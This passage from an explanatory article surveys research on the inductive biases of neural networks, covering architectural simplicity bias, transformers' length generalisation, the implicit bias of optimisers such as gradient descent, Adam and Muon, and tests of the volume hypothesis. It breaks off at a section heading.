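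In one experiment, ten-layer networks trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs until they got every training label right. They were then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set. When the target function was simple, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Over 1,000 random starts, the function the σ = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned more complex ones.

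The σ = 8 networks are still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that they produce each of the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. They are nevertheless more likely to compute a complex function, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) shrinks as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. If P(f) shrinks only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.2K), and a level 100 bits higher is about a million times as likely.

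Changing σ also changes where the optimiser starts, which alone might have caused the difference. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training without simulating the optimiser. They measured the probability that random weights give a function of each complexity, then multiplied it by the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples, which is about (1 − ε)^m. The product closely matched the complexities that trained networks reached, for both values of σ and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 inputs.

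Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where generalisation got worse as σ or the number of layers increased. The advantage of the more strongly biased networks also shrank when they corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex. The full prediction can't be computed for systems this large, so here the explanation relies on their resemblance to the seven-input case. The paper attributes P(f) to the architecture, but the comparison of σ = 1 with σ = 8 changes only the distribution of starting weights, so the bias depends on both.

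### Networks that are logical formulas

Lempel–Ziv complexity has no particular connection to how a network computes. Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), builds a network whose natural measure of complexity can be read directly from its weights.

Any function of yes-or-no inputs can be written as a list of conditions joined by OR, where each condition joins inputs or their negations by AND, as in "(x₁ and not x₂) or x₃". In Mingard's network, each hidden neuron computes one condition. Its weights are +1 for an input that must be 1, −1 for an input that must be 0, and 0 for an input that doesn't matter. Adding a constant of 1 minus the number of +1 weights makes the neuron output 1 exactly when its condition holds. For "x₁ and not x₂", the constant is 0, and the sum x₁ − x₂ is positive only for the input (1, 0). The output neuron then computes the OR,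 and one more setting can reverse all the answers. The first layer has one non-zero weight for each time an input appears in the formula, so the smallest number of these weights that can compute a function is the length of its shortest formula.

There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, and 100 million random weight settings produced all but 631 of them. Constant functions were the most common, and functions with longer formulas were generally less likely. But functions with formulas of the same length could differ greatly in probability. For example, the parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, was much rarer than functions of the same formula length that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s.

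Training gave corresponding results. Gradient descent can't adjust weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, so Mingard trained a network with seven inputs using an algorithm that samples weight settings at random in proportion to how well they fit. The network eventually learned the parity of up to four of the inputs. It never beat chance on the parity of six or seven, and for seven, more data lowered its test accuracy. Flipping any single input reverses seven-bit parity, so a learner that tends to give similar inputs the same label makes more errors when more of a test input's neighbours are in the training data.

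Adding weight decay multiplied a function's probability by roughly e^(−λL), where L is the length of its shortest formula and λ is the strength of the penalty. With weight decay, the network reached 100% test accuracy on four-bit parity, and its weights encoded the shortest formula, which has eight conditions. This is evidence about which program the network learned, not just which function, but the network was designed so that its weights represent a formula.

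### Transformers and sensitive functions

A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and uses an operation called attention to let each position use information from others. Its bias differs from that of a fully connected network. One way to describe this bias is by the sensitivity of the functions it favours. A function's sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would change its output if flipped one at a time. It is 0 for a constant function, 1 for a function that copies one input, and n, the maximum, for the parity of n inputs.

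Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), found that transformers with random weights are more biased towards low-sensitivity functions than random LSTMs are. When trained on functions that depend on only a few inputs, transformers also generalised well despite noisy labels, while LSTMs overfitted. Hahn and Rofin offered an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). They proved that when inputs are long, a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only at isolated settings of its weights, where a small change stops it computing the function. Random initialisation or an optimiser would rarely reach such settings.

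*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on a version of parity in which only about half of the input bits count. The network has to learn which bits count, and there are 252 ways to choose half of 10 bits and 184,756 ways to choose half of 20. Transformers coped better with noisy labels than fully connected networks did, but had trouble with long parities. Fully connected networks handled complex parities better and improved steadily with more data.

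More data could lower the transformers' test accuracy. In one comparison, accuracy fell when Paren increased the training set from 8,000 examples to 240,000, even though Paren also doubled the width factor and the number of training steps. Training accuracy was low too, so the transformer had not overfitted; it still learned too slowly to fit the function in the steps allowed. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Paren gave larger datasets proportionally more steps, enough to train on each example about 320 times.

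The comparison isn't controlled, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks at the same width setting, and only the transformers used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These differences could account for some of the resistance to noise. Long parities are also known to be hard for gradient-based learning in general. Paren cites a theoretical result that a single attention head can pick out the relevant bits efficiently, while a fully connected network of the same size cannot. So a transformer's difficulty with parity doesn't necessarily mean that the architecture lacks a good solution.

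### Short programs and longer inputs

Sensitivity doesn't help much in predicting how a transformer will handle inputs longer than any in its training data. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every length. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer's layers can do, such as selecting earlier positions that match some condition and combining what they hold. The conjecture also requires the training data to be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs. It is unusually specific because it measures program length in a particular language.

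A short program can copy a sequence in which no token repeats. It looks up the last token it wrote in the original and writes the token that follows. If tokens repeat, the lookup has several matches, and the program must keep track of positions, which is difficult in restricted RASP. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained to copy generalised to longer sequences when no token repeated, but not when tokens did. Transformers also generalised well on counting and sorting, but not on parity or ordinary addition. Based on the conjecture, Zhou and colleagues gave addition a shorter program by writing the answer with its last digit first and marking corresponding digits with matching labels, which improved generalisation.

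Huang and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), later proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner that uses an explicit rule to choose among the transformers that fit the data. Their experiments on a range of algorithmic tasks largely agreed with the conjecture. The proof does not cover transformers trained by SGD or Adam, for which the support is still only empirical.

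More recently, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*) trained transformers to copy sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and tested them on sequences of 16 to 20. They used only eight different tokens, so every test sequence contained repeats. A standard transformer failed completely on the longer sequences, as the conjecture predicts. Accuracy improved with a different way of representing positions, and improved further when they also tuned some of the network's internal operations. The tuning used sequences of up to 15 tokens, but the final training did not. Which programs are short for a transformer therefore depends on details of its design.

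### What counts as simple

This dependence is the main objection to saying that architectures favour simple functions. There are many measures of simplicity, and they rank functions differently. The table shows how four functions of seven inputs score on three measures used in this research. Entropy is lowest when nearly all outputs are the same. Formula length is the number of terms in the shortest formula of the kind Mingard's network computes.

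| Function | Entropy (bits) | Sensitivity | Formula length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if all seven inputs are 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 7 |
| Parity of all seven inputs | 1 | 7 | 448 |

The all-ones detector is simpler than copying an input when measured by entropy or sensitivity, but more complex when measured by formula length. Copying and parity have the same entropy, although they are at opposite ends of the scale on the other two measures. A programmer would call parity simple, since a few lines of code compute it for inputs of any length.

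Paren lists further definitions of simplicity from the literature, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, the number of weights a model needs to learn a feature, and how easily the feature can be read off an untrained network. In Paren's view, these measures all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, and will usually agree outside carefully constructed cases. That may be right for most functions, but parity and copying are ordinary functions for which a general appeal to simplicity gives the wrong prediction. A function with a short program may still be rare among random networks or hard to learn. For example, if a fully connected network learns to copy binary numbers from odd numbers only, the last bit is always 1 in its training data, and nothing in the architecture carries over the pattern "output equals input" from the other positions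 to the last one.

Moving from yes-or-no inputs to images adds another problem, because images can be close together or far apart. Researchers often call a network simple if its output changes little as its input changes. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point out in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that this confuses complexity with scale. The functions x and 10x are both straight lines, but the output of 10x changes ten times as much.

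Chang and colleagues proposed measuring simplicity bias by comparing a network's sensitivity to coarse features of an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. They tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a setting that makes the network's neurons respond more smoothly. As they increased the smoothing in one version of CLIP, the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. In a larger version, the ratio also rose overall, but unevenly. The test assumes that more smoothing means a stronger simplicity bias, so it can't settle which measure is correct. They also found that no single strength of bias was best. Models with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution data, while models with a weaker one better resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors.

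So the defensible claim is that a given architecture favours functions that are simple by a measure suited to it. We can use this claim to predict which functions the architecture favours only if we state the measure beforehand, as in the RASP conjecture.

### One architecture for every task

If architectures differ in what they favour, one that suits a task should learn it faster and generalise better. Teney and colleagues tested how far the standard transformer is from the best architecture for a given task. They replaced its fixed non-linear operations with adjustable curves, tuned the curves on held-out data from one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the tuned architectures learned two to three times as fast as the standard one. On some tasks, whether the standard transformer succeeded depended on the random seed, and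 tuning removed this variation.

An architecture tuned for one algorithmic task usually helped only with that task or a close relative, such as addition with the digits reversed, and many did worse than the standard transformer on other tasks. Gains on English text and computer code were smaller but carried over much better between datasets. The standard transformer therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for language but poorly suited to algorithmic tasks. Teney and colleagues did not tune one architecture on several algorithmic tasks at once, so a better compromise may exist.

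### Offsetting architecture with starting weights

Starting weights need not be random. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked whether well-chosen starting weights could give different architectures the same bias. They chose the weights by meta-learning across a family of tasks. For each task, the procedure takes one training step on a few examples, measures the loss on other examples from that task, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss. After many tasks, the network can learn a new one in a single step from its starting weights. They did this with 430 models, covering fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

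In one experiment, the networks had to learn from five labelled images a rule about objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. When they started from random weights, their accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 63.5% for fully connected networks to 71.7% for convolutional ones. When they started from the tuned weights, their accuracy after one step ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%, so the gap between the best and worst architectures fell from about 8 points to 3.5.

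A harder task was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets after five examples of each, where guessing gives 5%:

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Tuned on 30 alphabets | Tuned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

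With tuned starting weights, the transformer outperformed a convolutional network that started from random weights, even though convolutional networks are designed for images. But the LSTM stayed far behind, and the convolutional network's performance fell the least when the tuning covered only ancient alphabets. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except when a task differs a lot from those used for tuning. Their procedure also tuned a separate learning rate for each weight, so the starting weights don't account for all of the improvement. The tuned weights also contain information from thousands of related tasks that the networks with random starting weights were never trained on.

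That information can also mislead. In a third experiment, the networks learned from noisy examples to give the remainder when a whole number is divided by a given divisor. Networks tuned on divisors from 1 to 20 had average squared errors below 0.3 on those divisors, but every architecture's error was above 50 on divisors from 21 to 40. One LSTM kept producing curves like those for the smaller divisors, although its examples clearly didn't fit them. With 100 examples of a new divisor, a fully connected network that read numbers in binary had an error of 52 when it started from its tuned weights, and 25 after ten training steps from random weights.

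## How the optimiser chooses between solutions with equal loss

A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, outputs w₁a + w₂b for the input (a, b). Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the target 5. The loss is squared error, so every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss. The table shows where three training runs end. The equal-steps rule changes both weights by the same amount at each step, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

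| Rule | Starting weights | Final weights | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Equal steps | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

All three runs use the same data, loss and architecture, and each fits the example perfectly. Their different outputs for (1, 0) therefore come entirely from the starting weights and the update rule.

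### Why gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights

The gradient of the squared error is the training input, (1, 2), multiplied by a number that depends on the current error, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits the training example is (1, 2) itself. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1). Because (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, the squared length of a solution is 5 + 5s² by Pythagoras's theorem, which is smallest when s = 0. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

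The starting point (3, 0) equals 0.6 × (1, 2) + 1.2 × (2, −1). Training never changes the second term, so the run ends at (1, 2) + 1.2 × (2, −1) = (3.4, 0.8), which is the solution closest to the starting point. The colour-and-shape classifier kept its starting difference u − v for the same reason.

The argument works for any linear model under squared error. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to all of those inputs. If that part starts at zero, training ends at the smallest-norm solution. A small norm limits how much the output can vary on new inputs, because moving an input by some distance changes the output by at most that distance times the norm.

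The equal-steps rule minimises the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. If neither weight is above 5/3, then w₁ + 2w₂ is at most 5, so no solution has a smaller largest weight than (1.67, 1.67).

These results also depend on how the network represents its weights. Suppose that w₁ = p² and w₂ = q², and that gradient descent adjusts p and q in very small steps, starting from 0.1 each. The gradient for each number is proportional to the number itself, so both grow exponentially, q at twice the rate of p. Training ends near w₁ = 0.16 and w₂ = 2.42. Smaller starting values bring it closer to (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input and has the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of the weights) of any solution. Woodworth and colleagues proved more generally that networks of this kind minimise the ℓ1 norm when they start very small and the ℓ2 norm when they start very large. *From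 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a statement about an optimiser's implicit bias is incomplete unless it specifies the parameterisation.

### Maximum margins

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. With labels y of +1 and −1, a linear classifier has the margin m = y(w · x) on an example, and its loss is log(1 + e^−m). The data is linearly separable if some setting of the weights gets every training label right. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any predicted label. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights grow forever, and the predicted labels depend only on the direction in which the weights grow.

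Soudry and colleagues (2018) worked out that direction in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient with a strength of about e^−m, so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, and the direction of the weights approaches that of a combination of those examples alone. Soudry and colleagues proved that this leads to the maximum-margin boundary, which separates the two classes while staying as far as possible from the nearest example. The weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that give every example a margin of at least 1 define the same boundary, so gradient descent is again biased towards small weights.

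Unlike squared error, logistic loss makes the starting weights irrelevant in the limit, because the weights keep growing until their starting values are negligible by comparison. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines how far this holds for practical networks. Training approaches the limit slowly, because each example's pull on the weights shrinks as e^−m, where m is its margin. The margins therefore grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps, and adding 1 to every margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps in total. Real training usually stops well before the direction of the weights has settled.

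The result extends to some deeper networks. If all the layers are linear and fully connected, gradient descent finds the maximum ℓ2 margin. If each layer only rescales individual inputs, gradient descent finds boundaries that use few inputs, as in the example with p and q. In ReLU networks without skip connections and with almost no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved that once the loss on these networks is low enough, gradient descent in very small steps moves towards weights that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a maximum, so the network may not have the largest margin even among nearby solutions. Margin maximisation has nevertheless helped to explain a network that learned modular addition.

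### Where norms fail

Razin and Cohen found a case where the optimiser's solution doesn't minimise any norm, so it can't be predicted by solving a separate norm-minimisation problem. The product of two 2×2 weight matrices must have 1 in the top right, 1 in the bottom left and 0 in the bottom right. The top-left entry can be anything.

With suitable starting weights and very small steps, the determinant of the product (top left times bottom right, minus the product of the other two entries) keeps its original sign. If that sign is positive, then as training brings the two 1s into place and the bottom-right entry towards 0, the top-left entry must exceed roughly 1 divided by the bottom-right entry. The top-left entry therefore grows without limit, even though a moderate value there would make every norm smaller. The two rows become nearly proportional, as in a matrix of rank 1, so a preference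 for low rank describes this run better than a preference for small weights.

Vardi and Shamir proved that even for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error, no nontrivial formula based on the final weights correctly predicts which solution gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. But they also proved that this solution's ℓ2 norm is at most twice the smallest possible, so the norm is still useful as an approximation, at least for one neuron.

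### Adam and Muon

Language models are usually trained with Adam, and rarely with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. When gradients are steady, this gives every weight a step of about the same size, much like the equal-steps rule.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam finds a different boundary from gradient descent. On linearly separable data with logistic loss, and with a learning rate that shrinks slowly enough, Adam converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin, which is the largest margin possible when no weight may exceed a fixed size. Suppose a linear classifier predicts A for positive scores and B for negative ones, and is trained on the input (1, 2) with the label A. Starting from zero, gradient descent grows the weights in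 the direction (1, 2), while Adam grows them in the direction (1, 1). On the new input (3, −2), the first classifier's score is proportional to 3 − 4 = −1 and the second's to 3 − 2 = 1, so the one trained with gradient descent predicts B and the one trained with Adam predicts A.

That theorem covers Adam when each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can lose this bias when it uses one example at a time, because its running average of squared gradients then mixes the gradients of different examples. If two examples give one weight the gradients 3 and −1, and another weight the gradients 1 and 1, both weights have an average gradient of 1. But the square root of the average square is about 2.24 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so the first moves less than half as far. For one special class of data, Adam with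 single examples provably reaches the maximum ℓ2 margin, like gradient descent. Changing the batch size, which engineers often do for speed, can therefore change which solution Adam favours. Signum, an optimiser that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, keeps its ℓ∞ bias at every batch size if it averages over enough steps.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix stretches inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon replaces the singular values of each update with 1, so directions that gradient descent would change by different amounts all change equally. Adam does roughly the same for individual weights. The corresponding measure of a matrix's size is the spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable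 Data* (2025) extends the margin analysis to several classes and to such matrix norms, and shows that Muon maximises the margin for a given spectral norm.

This result assumes that Muon equalises the singular values exactly, but practical versions do this only approximately, to save time. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies when Muon loses its spectral bias and instead favours the solution that gradient descent would find, which has the maximum margin for a given Frobenius norm (the ℓ2 norm of all the matrix's entries).

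### Different kinds of solution in trained networks

All these theorems concern linear classifiers, where the choice of optimiser affects only the angle of a flat boundary. In a network with a hidden layer, it can also affect the boundary's shape. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent and Adam on two-layer ReLU networks trained to separate synthetic clusters of points. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that passed closer to the points than necessary. Adam used more varied features and produced a bent boundary, closer to that of the best possible classifier. It scored higher on ordinary test data and under some distribution shifts, and also did better on several datasets in which an easy cue is misleading.

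Here the simpler solution was worse. This seems to conflict with older experiments, in which SGD often generalised better than adaptive methods such as Adam. Neither ranking is likely to hold for all tasks, since each depends on which optimiser favours solutions that more closely resemble the rule that generated the data.

*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) trained networks to predict financial time series, which are mostly noise. Networks trained with different optimisers reached statistically indistinguishable test losses but learned different functions.

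Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should therefore design optimisers to produce solutions with the properties they want, as they already do with architectures. They write that the field currently judges optimisers mostly by how fast they converge. Their paper is a position paper, and designing an optimiser this way requires knowing which properties it will favour in a large network, where the theorems above do not apply.

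### Step size and gradient noise

The step size also rules out some solutions. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1, each step halves the distance if c = 5, but if c = 25 it overshoots and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose curvature is above 2/η, so larger steps favour flatter minima.

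Flatness depends on the weights, though, and both flat and sharp solutions can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the outputs the same.

SGD also adds noise, because it estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found that this noise can pull a network towards weight settings that make it act like a smaller network. SGD can never leave these settings once it reaches them. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and the neuron outputs zero when it receives zero, as ReLU neurons do, then the gradient for those weights is also zero. The weights never change, and the network behaves as if the neuron did not exist. Likewise, two neurons in the same layer with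 identical weights always receive identical updates, so they act as one. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each has 200 settings of the first kind, one for each neuron, and 9,900 of the second, one for each pair of neurons in the same layer.

Noise pulls a network into such a trap because gradient noise near the trap shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, so each step multiplies that distance by a random factor. For example, each step might multiply a weight near zero by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so after 50 of each it has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size. The average weight across runs still grows by 5% per step, but only because a few lucky runs grow enormously.

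Chen and colleagues derived a condition for this in one dimension. If the loss pushes the weight away from zero at rate μ and the noise has strength ζ, the weight still collapses to zero whenever ζ²/2 is greater than μ. The weight can therefore settle at a local maximum of the training loss. In their example, the loss has minima at +1 and −1 and a peak at 0, and the weight ends up at 0 once ζ exceeds about 1.41.

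The strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so high learning rates and small batches make collapse more likely. Chen and colleagues found vanished and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, and showed in a simplified linear model that the collapse improved generalisation. This is one explanation for why a long early phase with a high learning rate often helps. Their derivation replaces SGD's separate steps with a continuous random process, and in many dimensions the condition is sufficient for collapse but not necessary. The architecture determines which traps exist.

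### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

An optimiser can have a bias of its own and still add little, if the architecture has already settled most of the outcome. Testing this requires a learner with no optimiser, such as the one that draws random networks until one fits the training set. For a function f that fits the training set S, the probability of ending up with f is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

The parameter-function map determines P(f), the share of random networks that compute f. P(S) is the share that fit the training set. If f fits the training set, P(f)/P(S) is its Bayesian posterior probability, with the architecture's bias as the prior.

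Mingard and colleagues compared this distribution with the one from their repeated SGD runs. In their main experiment, they trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. They again defined a function as a list of labels for 100 test images. Random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels, so they could not sample P_B directly and instead estimated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide.

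Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from each distribution. Out of about 10^30 possible functions, the two methods found 913 in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian sampler's. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities for functions like these usually agreed within a factor of ten. SGD averaged 1.88% error and the Bayesian sampler 1.61%. The probabilities agreed more closely with larger training sets, and they were also correlated for Adam and other variants of SGD, for convolutional networks and LSTMs, and for film reviews as well as images. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture's bias is the main influence on which function SGD finds, and that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate have second-order effects.

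The close agreement between random sampling and SGD does not seem to arise merely because each gets only about two of the 100 images wrong. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps, had a similar error of 1.69%, but the functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability. Random sampling matched SGD better than this idealised version of gradient descent did.

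But the Bayesian side of the comparison describes infinitely wide networks, so the experiment cannot show how well finite ones would match. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, and the agreement might not extend to new kinds of inputs.

### The volume hypothesis

If random networks that fit the training data generalise as well as trained ones, networks may generalise simply because good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones. Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), tested this "volume hypothesis" without approximation by drawing random weights until they fit the training data, a method called guess-and-check. With few training examples, guess-and-check and a gradient-free search that tries changes to the weights both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

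Guess-and-check is feasible only on tiny training sets. If random networks were no better than coin tosses, fitting 32 binary labels would take about four billion attempts on average, and each extra example would double that number.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that its setup had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check scored 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD's score rose to 96.3%. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first gets every label right. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops close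 to the first solution it finds. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change the predicted label.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guess-and-check solutions that already fitted every training example, and further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. Wider networks helped SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Deeper networks made guess-and-check worse and SGD either worse or no better, so the effect of depth seems to come from the architecture. None of these experiments used more than 32 training images.

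The theory is also divided. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that guess-and-check with ReLU networks generalises whenever a smaller network can explain the data. Suppose the small network has w neurons per layer and the large one has W. Fixing the roughly wW weights per layer that feed the w useful neurons is enough to reproduce the small network inside the large one. The other weights can be almost anything, provided that the useful neurons take no input from the neurons those weights feed. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, about 99% of the weights are free, so copies of the small network take up a comparatively large share of weight space. A network that fits the data by accident has no such advantage. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the number of fixed weights and the depth of the small network, instead of with the square of W. The result still holds when a limited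 number of labels are corrupted.

Their guarantee weakens as W increases, but it is only an upper limit on the error, so the error itself may not grow. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess-and-check does generalise worse as the network gets wider in matrix factorisation, which is close to the two-matrix example above. The paper describes this as the first case where guess-and-check is provably worse than gradient descent. Extra depth improves guess-and-check in this setting, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found with their 16 to 32 images.

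Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, approached the volume hypothesis from physics, using methods for simulating molecules to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, the typical network with a low training loss performed at least as well on test data as one trained by SGD. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a related study of networks that memorise first and generalise only much later, reports that typical solutions had an even larger advantage, because gradient-based optimisers got stuck in solutions that generalise badly.

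In their test on handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues used 250 training images and a network with only 362 parameters. The volume hypothesis is meant to solve a puzzle about networks with far more parameters than examples, and this network barely qualifies. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one case it faded at a width of 1,000.

### Dataset size as a reconciliation

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the tests unfavourable to the hypothesis had used very few examples, while the favourable ones had used more. They therefore measured random and trained solutions on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1.

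Guess-and-check would take too long on 600 images, so Pakman and colleagues used a random walk through weight space, known as the Wang–Landau algorithm. The walk flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours moves towards combinations it currently estimates to be rare, and each visit raises the estimate for the combination visited. When the walk spends about equal time on all the combinations, the estimates give the relative volume of each. The researchers then looked up the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors.

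The table gives the results for their base network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On the digits, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. The advantage was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for every network on both datasets, although for a deeper network on the digits it rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The test accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly around the most common value as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture's bias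 becomes the stronger influence as data accumulates.

The size of this effect depends on the measure. Both methods are approaching 100% accuracy, which shrinks any gap measured in percentage points. With 30 digits, the base network's random solutions made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. By this ratio, the optimiser's advantage grew with more data for all three networks on the digits and shrank for all three on the clothing. The reconciliation therefore has good support on the clothing, but on the digits it depends on the choice of measure.

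The experiment also provides little evidence that gradient noise helped. Training on the whole dataset at once scored higher than training on small batches in 16 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs.

Pakman and colleagues object to treating volume as a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so saying that good solutions fill more space partly restates what needs explaining. They think good solutions fill more space because of the architecture's simplicity bias, which one can define without mentioning a test set.

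They measured small networks with binary weights rather than the continuous weights of ordinary networks. Their version of gradient descent keeps continuous weights in the background, uses only their signs to compute outputs, and updates them with Adam. The largest training sets contained 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and the longest calculation still took 645 hours. They also compared accuracy, whereas Mingard and colleagues compared individual functions. Two learners with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, as the networks trained on financial data did, so even equal accuracy would not show that the optimiser had no effect on which function a network learned.

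## How the favoured solution changes with more data and longer training

The tests of the volume hypothesis compared solutions that fit every training example. Often, though, a more complex solution fits slightly better than a simpler one, and the better choice depends on the amount of data. A simple rule that is right 95% of the time may be the better choice after 100 examples but not after a million. More data or longer training can therefore change which program a set-up favours, even if everything else stays the same.

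### The crossover

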